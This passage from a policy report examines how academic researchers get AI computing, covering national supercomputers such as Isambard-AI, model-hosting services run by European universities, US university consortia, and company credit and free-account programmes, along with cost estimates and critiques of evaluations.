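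According to Salmon's summary of the results, the consultants called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" for a government project. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. The vast majority of survey respondents thought the benefits outweighed the time and effort of getting access, and about two-fifths of users said access had led to innovations or new products or services. Capacity was sufficient during the period studied, although demand was starting to approach the limit.

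The project count is reliable because it comes from the programme's records, and it shows wide use within a minority of institutions. Britain has more than 140 universities, so most had no project. Participating universities averaged nearly ten projects each, which suggests that access spreads quickly once a few people on a campus know how to apply. Use has grown since. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports about 1,000 projects and over 4,000 users in Isambard-AI's first year.

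A survey of users can show whether the application form is too long or the software is hard to use, but it is a poor way to learn what the machine achieved. A team that reports a new product might have built it without the AIRR, either on rented GPUs or a few months later on a campus cluster. Users who found the AIRR a waste of time have less reason to answer, and the survey leaves out people who never applied.

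Comparing accepted applicants with rejected ones would be a better test. Suppose reviewers score proposals out of 100 and accept those with 70 or more. Projects that scored 69 and 71 are about equally good, so differences in their outcomes are probably due to the allocation. If 45 percent of the projects just above the cutoff lead to a paper on a large open model within two years, and 30 percent of those just below it do, access accounts for about 15 percentage points. Evaluators could also ask the rejected teams where they found computing instead. If most of them rented it within a month, the programme mainly saved accepted teams money.

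This method works only if a programme rejects some good proposals, and in its first stage the AIRR apparently had room for most of them. The comparison is becoming possible as demand catches up with capacity. The method also needs data on rejections. The *FAIR-Compute* team asked British operators for anonymised job records and, where possible, reasons for rejection, but no operator could release a dataset on workable terms before the project ended, so the team had to use American data for its simulations. The cheapest way to improve future evaluations would be for UKRI to keep applicants' scores and ask all applicants for permission to contact them later.

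### A demand forecast that doesn't add up

In a separate report for the government, the consultancy Technopolis forecasts Britain's demand for AI computing. According to Salmon, it puts current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031.

These numbers are very hard to believe. A year has 8,760 hours, so using 33 billion H100-hours in a year would take 3.8 million H100s running without pause, and 40 billion would take 4.6 million. Even the lower figure is more than twice the number that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. *UK public-sector AI compute* quotes a total of 4.1 million H100s for all the American frontier data centres that Epoch AI tracks. The forecast for 2031 works out at 126 million H100s, about six times the world total that Epoch AI's figures implied for the end of 2025.

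The estimate of 33 billion GPU-hours also conflicts with the same report's figure that national programmes meet around 15 percent of the country's demand for advanced computing. Fifteen percent of 33 billion is about 5 billion GPU-hours, but Isambard-AI could supply at most 47.7 million in a year, about a hundredth of that.

Changing billions to millions would not resolve the discrepancy, because 15 percent of 33 million hours is far less than Isambard-AI alone can deliver. Perhaps the 15 percent is a share of users rather than hours, or the total includes ordinary commercial use of chatbots on servers abroad. The growth rate may be more useful than the totals, because an error in the units would affect the starting and final figures equally. The rise from 33–40 billion to 1.1 trillion is about thirtyfold, or roughly a doubling every year. The totals are not a sound basis for deciding how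 many GPUs universities need until somebody explains the units.

The survey behind the study also relied on self-selected respondents. The government invited anybody who used or expected to use such computing to respond, through channels such as the trade association techUK's *Call for input*, and Technopolis acknowledges that current users of national facilities were probably over-represented. Allowing for that probable bias, almost half of users got computing from local or private clusters, and national facilities accounted for just under a third of academic use. Technopolis also found that, over five years of publications, references to AI had grown fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200 percent. Those fields presumably started from very few references, but many of their researchers will be new to supercomputers.

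### Europe, India and Canada

The European Union and its member states buy supercomputers together through EuroHPC. Since late 2024, EuroHPC has been adding AI Factories, centres that combine computing time with support staff. Companies can request 5,000 GPU-hours through an entry-level route, enough to run eight GPUs for 26 days, or up to 50,000 through a faster one. Scientific projects have a separate route. EuroHPC is also building a common platform that will let researchers log in once and manage allocations on machines in several countries. *FAIR-Compute* presents this platform as a model for Britain.

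The IndiaAI Mission subsidises the rental of GPUs from private companies, with the government paying up to 40 percent of the price for start-ups, researchers and students. In 2025 the government reported an average subsidised price of about 65 rupees per GPU-hour, or roughly $0.75, for a pool of some 38,000 GPUs. At that rate eight GPUs cost about $6 an hour, compared with $21 at the American price used earlier, though the Indian average includes cheaper chips than the H100. Users still pay the rest, so the scheme helps groups with small budgets more than groups with none.

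Canadian academics can use the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's clusters at lower priority without a competition, or compete once a year for larger guaranteed shares. The lower-priority access suits a researcher who wants to try an open model next week and can wait in the queue. In December 2024, the federal government also announced a strategy worth up to C$2 billion for AI computing, including up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing.

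### How fast the machines age

Critics of public supercomputers point out that governments buy slowly and chips improve quickly. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers between November 2025 and November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. ARCHER2, Britain's main general-purpose supercomputer, opened in 2021 and closes in 2026.

A machine that falls in the ranking remains just as useful for a given model, because its chips are as fast as they were when new. Older machines become a problem when the largest models no longer fit on a single older server, as with Kimi K3, because spreading a model over many older chips is wasteful and takes skill. A programme can reduce this problem by buying in stages, as Britain has in Cambridge, and by keeping older GPUs for small models and teaching.

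### Start-ups and the competition for time

University researchers share many of these machines with companies, whose requests can be large. Sovereign AI, a British government fund that invests in start-ups, also gives them time on the AIRR. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU-hours in total. Supplying that would take Isambard-AI's full capacity for 17 months. The average request was about 335,000 GPU-hours, more than thirty times a Gateway award.

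Applicants overstate their needs when computing time is free because they have no reason to ask for less. Governments can fairly argue that public machines should help the economy as well as universities, but London Economics links the growing pressure on capacity partly to allocations for that purpose. One safeguard is to reserve a share of the time for academic research and publish how much of it researchers use.

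The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warns more broadly that public spending on computing may simply subsidise companies that already dominate the market. It recommends protecting these programmes from industry lobbying and considering conditions on who gets access. It would help universities if companies that train a model on free public GPUs had to release its weights.

### Do strong applicants take most of it?

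White's team found that the largest types of allocation dominated batch computing on ACCESS, while use of the programme's cloud machines was spread much more evenly.

Reviewers who look for good science will often find it in well-equipped groups, and a national machine exists partly for projects that fit nowhere else. Small awards also use little of the machine's capacity. A Gateway award is enough to run an eight-GPU server for seven weeks. A thousand of these awards, each used in full, would take 10 million GPU-hours, about a fifth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Most of the machine would still be available for large projects.

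Getting a thousand groups to apply is the harder problem. *FAIR-Compute* reports that the barriers are highest for early-career researchers without an established supervisor or a local software engineer, and for researchers in fields such as biology, medicine and the social sciences. They have to manage several accounts, write several proposals and use a command line. The evidence comes from interviews and a very small survey, so it cannot show how many people give up, but it is consistent with the American pattern, where gateways attract far more users than ordinary accounts do.

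### Batch queues and hosted models

Most national machines are poorly suited to hosting language models. Their batch systems start a job when GPUs come free and stop it at a time limit, but a hosted model has to be available whenever somebody sends it a question, so it occupies its GPUs even when idle. *FAIR-Compute* found that British operators divide their hardware into fixed parts for batch and interactive work, and that nobody has a good method for moving the boundary as demand changes.

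Many experiments on open models can be run through the queue without much difficulty. A job can load the model, process 50,000 prompts, save the answers and finish within a day. Queuing is a problem for studies in which people chat with the model live, investigations that need a few queries a day for months, and any service for a whole department. It also wastes computing capacity if fifty groups each load their own copy of the same model when one copy could serve most of them.

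Cloud-style machines, which let a program run indefinitely, would solve much of this. On ACCESS in 2023, they supplied less than 5 percent as much computing as batch machines did. techUK, which welcomed Britain's roadmap, noted that it includes buying commercial cloud time to complement the AIRR's supercomputers. Some universities have built their own hosting services.

### Would the money do more elsewhere?

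Official studies report high returns on public computing. The companion to the AIRR evaluation has a central estimate of £6 returned for every £1 of public spending. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer* (2026) gives £8.30.

The University of Edinburgh's *Supercomputer delivers £8 for every £1 spent* puts the cost of ARCHER2 at £100 million for the machine and £400 million in research funding, and attributes £3.7 billion of the £4.2 billion in benefits to academic research. Four-fifths of the cost was therefore research grants, so the ratio describes the return on the grants and the machine together. It does not show how much the same grants would have produced on rented computers. *FAIR-Compute* also warns that evaluations of different machines use different methods, so their ratios are not comparable. None of these evaluations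 compares a supercomputer with spending the same amount on engineers, data or API queries.

A national machine can be better value than renting GPUs if people use it heavily. Isambard-AI cost £225 million. If it runs for five years and users keep 80 percent of its GPUs busy, it delivers about 190 million GPU-hours at £1.18 each, or roughly $1.55, before running costs. Renting costs $2.60 per GPU-hour. At 50 percent use over four years, the cost of owning the machine rises to about $3.10 per GPU-hour, and renting would have been cheaper. Electricity and staff make ownership somewhat more expensive in both cases, and a government renting on that scale would presumably get a discount. Programmes that record only reserved hours can't tell whether their machines are used heavily enough to be good value.

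Spending on people is the more serious alternative, and just over half the researchers in CSET's survey made it their first choice. A national programme could attach some money for staff to its awards. At present, a group that wins 10,000 GPU-hours from the AIRR has three months to use them, and if its only engineer leaves in the first week, the hours will probably expire.

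## Case reports from universities that pool hardware and host models

Some universities keep an open model running on their own GPUs and let staff and students send it requests, much as they would use a company's API. This takes far fewer GPUs than loading a separate copy for every research group.

### Why one shared copy costs less

Batching lets a GPU read a model's weights once to generate the next token of several users' answers.

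Take Qwen3.8-27B at 8 bits on one H100. The weights take up 27 GB, and the chip can read about 3,350 GB a second. Suppose each user has a conversation of 10,000 tokens open. Its cache takes 0.66 GB, which the GPU also has to read at every step, so

time per step = (weights + users × cache per user) ÷ memory speed

| Users at once | Read per step | Time per step | Tokens a second per user | Tokens a second in total | Rental cost per million tokens |
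|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.7 GB | 8.3 ms | 121 | 121 | $5.96 |
| 32 | 48.0 GB | 14.3 ms | 70 | 2,235 | $0.32 |

With 32 users, each gets answers at a little over half the speed, and a token costs about an eighteenth as much. Real servers are slower because they also process prompts and never quite reach full memory speed. Mixture-of-experts models gain less from the first few extra users because those users' tokens go to different experts, which makes the GPUs read more weights.

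Sharing also reduces idle time. Suppose 20 groups each use the model a tenth of the time. If each group rented its own H100, the 20 GPUs would cost about $456,000 a year and sit idle 90 percent of the time. On average, two groups would be active at once, and if the groups work independently, more than five would be active only about 1 percent of the time. One H100 could therefore serve all 20 groups for about $22,800 a year.

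In practice, conference deadlines and teaching lead many groups to use the machine in the same week, so their demand is not independent. Ahmed and colleagues mention a ten-week engineering course at TU Delft in which 300 students need the model for weekly assignments.

Working services batch requests on this scale. *Managing AI Models*, a guide from the National Research Platform, an American network of shared GPUs, gives settings that let one model handle 128 requests at once. NHR@FAU, the high-performance computing centre at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany, can process 60 to 500 at once, depending on the model and the length of the texts, according to its *Request LLM API key & documentation*.

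### What the Dutch and German services can run

The workshop in Delft in March 2026 compared several of these services. Nebula, at VU Amsterdam, has two GPUs and has handled up to about 35 users at once. It can't yet spread a model over both GPUs, so every model has to fit on one. In August 2025 the service offered five models, of 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, according to VU Amsterdam's *LLMs in research* (2025). VU Amsterdam's *Nebula* advertises over 1,500 open models, which is the number in the online libraries the service draws on. The university asks researchers to include €10,000 to €20,000 for Nebula in their grant proposals.

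TULIP, at TU Delft, has three L40S cards with 48 GB each. Its *Model Alias Mapping* lists a 31-billion-parameter model for chat, a 27-billion-parameter model for code and a small model that turns text into numbers for searching. DeepSeek V4 Flash would not work in practice even on all three cards, because its 4-bit weights would take up 142 of the 144 GB. A fourth card would make room for it. FHGR, a Swiss university, uses four L40S cards to run a 122-billion-parameter model at 8 bits for about 15 students at a time, according to its *LLM Inferenz Server*.

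The AI Hub is a national pilot by SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions. Researchers can use it through an API or submit large batches of prompts, and the service can put idle models to sleep. Ahmed and her co-authors do not say how many GPUs it has, so it is unclear which large models it could hold.

Blablador, a model-hosting service at the Jülich research centre in Germany, began on a few RTX 3090s, gaming cards that can each hold Qwen3.8-27B at 4-bit precision. It has since moved towards supercomputers and cloud machines. A supercomputer could hold any current open model, but only if enough of the machine stays reserved for the service.

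Eindhoven University of Technology hosts the largest open models. TU/e Supercomputing Center's *Spike-1 provides SOTA sovereign LLMs access to all TU/e researchers* reports that in September 2026 the center ran Kimi K3 on 16 GPUs and an 8-bit version of GLM-5.3 on eight. Any researcher there can get access to the smaller models by email, with a weekly budget of 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens. That is plenty for trying out ideas, but the 50,000-prompt job described earlier generates 100 million output tokens and would take almost two years. Researchers who want a larger budget or one of the two largest models have to explain what is new about their project and why it needs this machine.

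| Service | GPUs | Largest current model it could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Nebula, Amsterdam | Two, used separately | Qwen3.8-27B, if the cards have 80 GB |
| TULIP, Delft | Three L40S | Qwen3.8-27B |
| NHR@FAU, Erlangen | Six H100-class GPUs from sponsors | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Spike-1, Eindhoven | B200s, up to 16 for one model | Kimi K3 |

A machine that can hold a model may still be too slow to serve a whole university. NHR@FAU (2026) points out that DeepSeek V4 Flash fits on two desktop mini-computers, but these would fall far short of demand at Erlangen. NHR@FAU ran Kimi K2.6 on eight workstation cards, which had little memory left for caches after loading the weights, and one user complained that sessions stalled in a queue.

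### Why universities host models at all

Privacy is one of the clearest reasons for universities to host models themselves. When researchers use a commercial API, a privacy officer may have to negotiate a contract and check how the company handles data, and repeat this for each provider. Meanwhile, many people use their own accounts. One institution at the Delft workshop had counted about 3.5 million calls a month from its network to commercial AI services.

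Local hosting lets researchers at Erlangen find and flag patients' details in medical records, and work on copyrighted texts that they could not send to a company. But keeping data on campus does not settle every legal question. Eindhoven rates its machine for data of low or medium sensitivity and does not guarantee that the service complies with European data protection law.

Stability is another reason to host models. When a company changes or withdraws a model halfway through a study, the researchers may have to repeat their experiments. A university that has the weights can keep running the same model for years, although many don't. TULIP's users request a model by a fixed name, such as "code", and TU Delft's *Changelog* records that the service assigned a new model to that name in June 2026. The same script run in May and July would have used two different models. NTNU, a Norwegian university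 that hosts Kimi K2.6, warns that it may update or remove models without notice. Researchers who need reproducible results should therefore record exactly which model they used and keep a copy of its weights.

Universities also want control over which models and safeguards they use, and some would rather not spend public money on overseas companies. Participants in Delft thought models six months behind the best commercial ones would be acceptable for many academic purposes if they were cheaper or easier to govern.

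### What it takes to keep a service running

A university that wants to host a model usually worries first about the price of GPUs, but the work continues long after they arrive. Staff have to choose new models, help users and replace software that its developers stop maintaining. Blablador is moving away from FastChat, the program it started with, because FastChat is no longer maintained.

Cooling limits which GPUs a data centre can take, so a university with money for newer chips may have nowhere to install them. Operators also reported failures of L40S cards and frequent failures of some high-end Grace Hopper chips, while those at Blablador found consumer cards surprisingly stable. These are impressions from a few sites rather than measured failure rates.

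The biggest surprise was how much computing agents use. An agent calls the model again at every step of a task, often with a long history attached, so one person using an agent can create as much work as a classroom of people chatting. In May 2025, HIFIS's *Looking for a GDPR-friendly Large Language Model?* advertised Blablador as free and without token limits. Blablador later had to limit requests as agents became more common, and SURF had a similar experience. Both found that agents and benchmark tests often use far more computing than ordinary users do, and in unpredictable bursts, so the number of users is a poor basis for deciding how many GPUs to buy.

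### Six months of hosting at Erlangen

NHR@FAU has published the best usage figures. It started its language model service in October 2025 with no funding, and by June 2026 it had issued more than 200 API keys, 70 percent of them to members of its own university. The service handled up to a million requests and more than 2 billion tokens in a day.

The ten heaviest users consumed far more tokens than all the others combined. One used almost 5 billion tokens in four weeks, over 15 percent of the total, and then went back to commercial agents because they were better. The whole service therefore averaged at most about 1.2 billion tokens a day, well below the peak.

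Most of the hardware came through favours. Groups at two other Bavarian universities lent six GPUs they had paid for, and Erlangen itself contributed one entry-level card. The centre's director paid for more GPUs from a discretionary budget. Even so, some requests took up to 45 minutes. In June the centre limited heavy use and removed several large models, including Kimi K2.6, because nobody would pay for the GPUs.

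NHR@FAU has many other GPUs, but the grants that funded most of them do not allow it to reserve them permanently for hosting, and other researchers' jobs already fill them. One partial workaround, used at Brookhaven National Laboratory, is to start a model as an ordinary batch job when the first request arrives and submit another job when the time limit runs out. Users may then have to wait for the new job to start, and the service runs on a single 40 GB GPU.

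NHR@FAU also rejected charging its users. A budget holder would have to approve every application, students would lose access, and the centre would need more staff to send out bills.

It is unclear whether the service saved money. NHR@FAU compares its output with OpenAI's high-end models, which cost $5 to $15 per million tokens. At those prices, 2 billion tokens would cost $10,000 to $30,000. But it also quotes $0.10 to $0.40 per million for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that it hosts, and at those prices the same tokens would cost $200 to $800. The service also ran larger models that cost more per token, so the value of its output lies between these estimates. The models it listed in June occupied about 15 H100s, besides other cards, and renting 15 H100s costs $936 a day. Hosting one copy on campus is much cheaper than hosting twenty, but it may still cost more than buying tokens, because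 commercial hosts also batch requests and have many more customers. Ahmed and her co-authors report a similar concern about lightly or occasionally used services in the Netherlands, where electricity is expensive.

The service also reproduced some of the inequality between institutions. It gives priority to sponsors, then serves other Bavarian universities if there is capacity, and usually refuses academics from elsewhere. When the sponsors' demand grew in June, the centre tightened the limits for Erlangen's users. NHR@FAU acknowledges that the cuts were hard on people whose institutions had invested little or nothing. Germany has a more open alternative in Göttingen, where anyone with an institutional account can generally use the locally hosted models, according to ErUM-Data-Hub's *LLM access*.

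NHR@FAU's account ends with testimonials from heavy users. One came from a student whose thesis used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model they could not otherwise have run, and another from a materials science group that extracted information from tens of thousands of papers. The testimonials are good evidence that the service is useful to some people, but the centre was also making a case for funding, and it did not ask people who gave up after a long wait. Because the centre doesn't store prompts, it knows how many tokens each key uses but not what the research was.

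Operators' reports are good sources on load, breakdowns and staffing, but, like the survey of AIRR users, they can't show how much research would have gone ahead anyway. They also probably underrepresent services that closed after a few months, since those are less likely to present at a workshop.

### What users of a hosted model cannot do

Most hosted models return only text. Users usually can't fine-tune them, because that would change the weights for everybody. They usually can't read the models' activations either, because that takes special software such as that of the National Deep Inference Fabric. Users also have to accept the host's choice of models. Switzerland's national supercomputing centre, CSCS, explains in *LLM Inference API Service* that it offers a small selection to keep its GPUs busy and costs down, and that it does not host private models.

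Some services are more flexible. *BLABLADOR* (Strube, 2025) describes a hub to which researchers can add models they have trained themselves. The National Research Platform is free to researchers at many American institutions. Its *Fair Use Policy* recommends that people who need more than its shared models can handle run their own copy of a model on its GPUs, where they could also inspect the model's internals.

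Hosted models are still useful for audits that rely on querying. TU Delft's *API Reference* lists a way to have the model continue raw text without the chat format, which the most successful tool in Sheshadri's auditing experiment required. An auditor at Delft could use such a tool without a GPU, though only on the models that TULIP runs.

### Pooled clusters

Universities that want to fine-tune models or study their internals can instead share a cluster. In October 2026 the White House announced the Southeast Regional Superintelligence Computing Consortium, which plans to build and share computing for scientific research. Albertson (2026), in *U of A Joins Consortium to Power Computing and Research*, lists 15 founding members in ten states: the universities of Alabama, Arkansas, Kentucky, Mississippi, Missouri, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Tennessee, as well as Auburn, Louisiana State, Mississippi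 State, Oklahoma State, Texas A&M, the University of Texas at Austin and Vanderbilt.

The members have already invested a total of about $1 billion in AI, but they committed that money separately, and the figure doesn't show how much they will spend on shared machines. Neither Albertson's announcement nor Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt among founding members of Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium* (2026) gives the number of GPUs, an opening date or rules for access.

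The consortium could still narrow the gap in access to computing. Ten of its 15 universities are in states that qualify for the federal programme to build up research capacity, where Allen and Taufer found much lower spending on computing research. Texas at Austin, by contrast, planned one of the largest academic clusters in the country. If researchers in Mississippi can use hardware like that, they could gain a lot. But all the founders are large research universities, and smaller colleges will benefit only if the members decide to let them in.

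New York's Empire AI is further along. Its founders include Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the state's two public university systems. Its second machine, Beta, went fully into service at the University at Buffalo in August 2026. The university's *Empire AI Beta now fully online* (2026) describes Beta as the most powerful academic research computer in the country. The university's *Breaking ground on Empire AI's permanent home* (2026) puts the whole project at $500 million, 20 times what Harvard is considering for its second cluster, and gives late summer 2028 as the expected opening date for the third phase.

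The two public systems have dozens of campuses, many of which mainly teach undergraduates and could never justify buying a server. Empire AI could therefore reach people whom most academic clusters don't serve, and usage figures for each campus would show whether it does. A new state centre at Binghamton University will use Empire AI's computing to test powerful AI systems, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026).

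In Pennsylvania, seven research-intensive universities have joined the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center and the state in a similar partnership, with more emphasis on practical uses for local industry. Other universities share a building. According to Brown University's *Brown joins collaborative computing center to meet growing data demands, expand research* (2026), Brown agreed in December 2026 to put its research computing in a Massachusetts data centre that several universities use, partly because the site has a low carbon footprint. Sharing a data centre can help with cooling and electricity even if each university keeps its own GPUs.

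Klosowski proposes that universities lend each other time on machines that would otherwise stand idle. The owner would put its own researchers first, decide what kinds of work to accept, and get something in return, such as computing time or a share of the research funding. He wants the National Science Foundation to try this with a small round of projects and publish what they cost before expanding it. Klosowski runs an AI infrastructure venture, so he has an interest in the idea, but the trial he proposes would be a sensible way to test it.

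The scheme depends on universities having spare computing time. NHR@FAU says its systems are full, and Harvard describes demand as almost endless. Small departmental servers may have more idle time, which would suit jobs that can stop and restart, such as working through a long list of prompts. It would be much less useful for running the largest models. Eight idle GPUs spread across four campuses have as much memory as a single server, but the parts of a model must exchange data for every token, and the internet is far too slow for that.

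## Company credits and accounts: what is awarded and what gets used

Researchers who cannot get time on a campus or national machine can ask a company for credits or a free account. Cloud credits pay for rented hardware, which can run any open model that fits on it. Most API credits and free accounts work only with the donor's own closed models.

### Offers that can pay for running an open model

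The basic cloud offers are small. Google's *Application guidelines* allow faculty and postdoctoral researchers a single award of up to $5,000, and doctoral students up to $1,000 a year. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives students up to $5,000 and sets no maximum for faculty. But it supports only certain kinds of projects, such as tests of whether research can move to the cloud, so someone who only wants to run GLM-5.2 would have to present the work as one of these projects. Modal, a smaller cloud company, offers up to $10,000 per project.

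Some universities run their own schemes with company credits. Stanford HAI's *Google Cloud Credit Grants*, funded by a gift from Google, offers up to $100,000, but only to Stanford researchers. The University of Washington eScience Institute's *AWS Cloud Credits for Research* offers up to $10,000. NVIDIA runs its own scheme, and its March 2026 *Call for Proposals* offers up to 30,000 hours on H100s, worth about $78,000 at Yuan and Long's rental price, to full-time faculty at universities that train doctoral students.

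The table shows how long each maximum award would pay for eight H100s at $2.60 per GPU-hour. The large cloud companies may charge more, which would shorten these times.

| Offer | Maximum | Time limit | Days on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, doctoral students | $1,000 a year | 12 months | 2 |
| Google Cloud, faculty and postdocs | $5,000, once | 12 months | 10 |
| AWS, students | $5,000 | 12 months | 10 |
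| Modal | $10,000 per project | 12 months | 20 |
| University of Washington | $10,000 | 6 months | 20 |
| Nvidia | 30,000 GPU-hours | 6 months | 156 |
| Stanford | $100,000 | 12 months | 200 |

In ten days, a well-configured server could run the 50,000-prompt job described earlier about 17 times, which is enough for a respectable small study.

Nvidia's award is much larger but less flexible. Recipients can use at most eight GPUs at once, which is enough to run GLM-5.2 at 4 bits but not Kimi K3. The 30,000 GPU-hours expire after six months, so using them all would require keeping all eight GPUs busy about 85 percent of the time. Projects that use AI models must also include Nvidia's own models "wherever possible", so a study of GLM-5.2 alone might not qualify.

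Google also lends its own AI chips, called TPUs, from a cluster of more than 1,000 devices, according to *TPU Research Cloud*. The chips are free for a limited time, but users pay for storage and for the ordinary machines that control the TPUs. Code written for Nvidia GPUs may need changes to run on TPUs.

The most relevant offer for fine-tuning comes from Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company whose Tinker service trains open-weight models on the company's hardware. The company advertises research grants starting at $5,000, and grants of $250 per student for university classes (*Tinker*). It also offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research, and one suggested topic is whether a model's safeguards survive further training (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*). An auditor could use the credits to run such tests without having to find a server.

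### Free accounts and API credits for closed models

OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, which expire after a year. Its newer programme instead provides free accounts to people at accredited universities with high research activity. OpenAI promises 10,000 accounts at first and 100,000 through 2027 (*Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, 2026). Each approved researcher can invite four colleagues, who count towards the total, so as few as 2,000 groups could take up the first 10,000 accounts. The programme is part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research.

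Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* also began with 10,000 places, in August 2026. It gives research groups up to 25 seats each for a year, so 400 groups taking the maximum could fill it. Standard seats are free and premium seats cost $15 a month each. Five premium seats cost $75 a month and come with $500 a month in API credits, or up to $6,000 over the year, which is six times OpenAI's API award. The plan covers the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science, engineering and related fields, so it is unclear whether a historian could join.

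For larger projects, Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in API credits through a programme called AI for Science.

Closed models can help with research on open ones. The automated auditor in Sheshadri's experiment ran on Claude Haiku, and a coding assistant can help a small group set up an open model. But a free account doesn't include the GPUs needed to run an open model, so a lab with 25 Claude seats and no hardware has an obvious reason to build its next project on Claude.

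### From an award to permitted use

A company can count an account as awarded before anyone uses it. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) uses the term "authorization gap" for the gap between winning access and having the university's permission to use it. Lavinda looks for this gap in programmes' published terms and in one university's handling of a request.

On 19 September 2026 Lavinda saved the public pages of 15 routes through which academics can get AI models or computing, and kept ten for analysis. OpenAI and Anthropic run six of the ten, universities or university groups run three, and the last is the NAIRR pilot. Three of the five excluded routes had closed to applications. The other two were Google's and Amazon's general credit programmes, which Lavinda left out because their pages did not mention AI. Those two are among the simplest ways to pay for running an open model, so the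 results mostly describe access to closed models.

Lavinda expected many hidden entry requirements, meaning steps that applicants could not complete without their university and that the eligibility rules did not mention. That hypothesis failed, since a strict count found only three across the ten programmes. Nine programmes stated who could apply. They were vaguer about what happened after the award:

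- Six gave no duration.
- Seven reported no measure of use or results.
- Between five and seven did not state who was responsible for how people used the access.

The last result is a range because Lavinda coded the pages twice, each time with the help of an AI model, and the two passes sometimes disagreed. The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

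The passes agreed for five of the ten programmes on whether an award winner could start the intended work without further action by the university. Chance alone would produce about three matches, so kappa is low, at (0.50 − 0.31) ÷ (1 − 0.31) = 0.28. Lavinda reports that eight or nine programmes did not establish a clear path from award to use, but the passes mostly rated the problem as "possible" or "unclear". Only one pass found a definite obstacle, and only in one programme.

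The two passes agreed on duration for every programme, but both may have been wrong about two of them. Neither recorded a duration for Stanford's Google credits or AI for Science. However, Stanford HAI's page limits the credits to one year and requires a final report with a list of publications, and an Anthropic help page gave a duration of six months for AI for Science in July 2026, when the maximum was $20,000. The pages may have changed, or Lavinda may have saved different ones. If both programmes did state a duration, the number without one falls from six to four. Stanford's required report would also reduce the number without a measure of use from seven to six.

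In the single case, Lavinda had received a 25-seat workspace, apparently under Anthropic's plan. University policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public or unrestricted research information, and received an automatic ticket. Lavinda had no substantive answer after 18 days, and still had none when the study came out.

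Lavinda was both the applicant and the author, and chose the case deliberately. The saved documents don't show the date of the request, so Lavinda supplied it from memory or private records. Eighteen days is not very long for a university office in September, and AWS takes 90 to 120 days to review an application for credits. The case shows how an award can get stuck but not how often this happens.

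Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), the legal terms of the offer, allows the company to end the free price if nobody uses an account for 90 days. A university that takes three months to approve an award may therefore lose the free price before anyone uses the account.

Lavinda proposes that companies publish the share of awards that lead to real use, how long recipients take to start, and how many projects are still active after, say, 90 days. The first and third should be easy to measure, since Anthropic must already track use to enforce its 90-day rule. In its announcement, OpenAI reports that 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, but that figure covers all users, not just recipients of free accounts. Until companies publish figures for recipients, the number of awards is only an upper limit on the number of groups that benefit.

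### The cost of applying and administering

Applications for company credits can be short. Stanford asks for one paragraph for awards up to $5,000, and Nvidia limits proposals to four pages. But getting a small award approved can take as much work as getting a large one approved. If the whole process takes 20 hours, a $5,000 award provides $250 per hour of work and a $1,000 award provides $50.

Some offers come with terms that need a lawyer's review. Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) requires anyone who applies on behalf of a university to have the authority to bind it legally, which a professor usually lacks. The university must cover the company's costs from any claim over the research, while the company limits its own liability to $100. The company pays no overhead, so a university that normally charges it must waive the charge, find the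 money elsewhere or turn the grant down. A separately negotiated agreement can replace these terms, which favours universities with contract staff who can ask for one.

Security approval is also easier at a university that has already vetted the cloud provider. Stanford has authorised Google Cloud for its most sensitive class of data, subject to a risk assessment. At other universities, Google applies any terms the university has negotiated, and researchers have to accept the standard terms if there is no agreement.

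Support staff can help with the rest. The University of Maryland's *Claude Team for Scientists* asks engineering labs to contact IT before applying, so that staff can plan the move. A ten-person group saves about $2,400 a year, but its members must switch between two workspaces. Vanderbilt publicises Nvidia's call for proposals and has an office that submits some of them. The University of Washington expects applicants to have someone with cloud skills before the credits arrive, which rules out many of the groups that most need help. Support therefore varies, and nobody has measured how much time it saves. Lavinda considers legal and security review plausible reasons for this delay but has no evidence that they caused it.

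Allen and Taufer argue more broadly that universities with proposal staff and lighter teaching loads can submit more and better applications for research money, win more of it, and use it to strengthen their position. At less well-equipped universities, professors have to prepare budgets, manage projects and handle compliance themselves, on top of their teaching.

Their data support only part of this argument. The recent drop in the National Science Foundation's success rate raised the average number of proposals per award from about 3.8 to 5.3. Each award therefore takes more work to win, and overhead payments do not reimburse the time spent on failed proposals. But Allen and Taufer have no figures on proposal staff, teaching loads or hours spent. They base their claim that universities often treat winning grants as a sign of excellence on their own experience and a study reporting the same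 perception among science faculty. They present much of the rest as questions for future surveys. The argument is a convincing account of how inequality could grow, but the size of the effect is unknown.

Credits cannot pay for the people who would do this work. Microsoft (2024) describes an exception to credit-only awards, a 2023 call for minority-serving institutions that offered $20,000 in cloud credits and $50,000 in unrestricted funding. A small college could have used the unrestricted funding to hire a part-time engineer or release a professor from teaching.

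### Speed, current hardware and no upkeep

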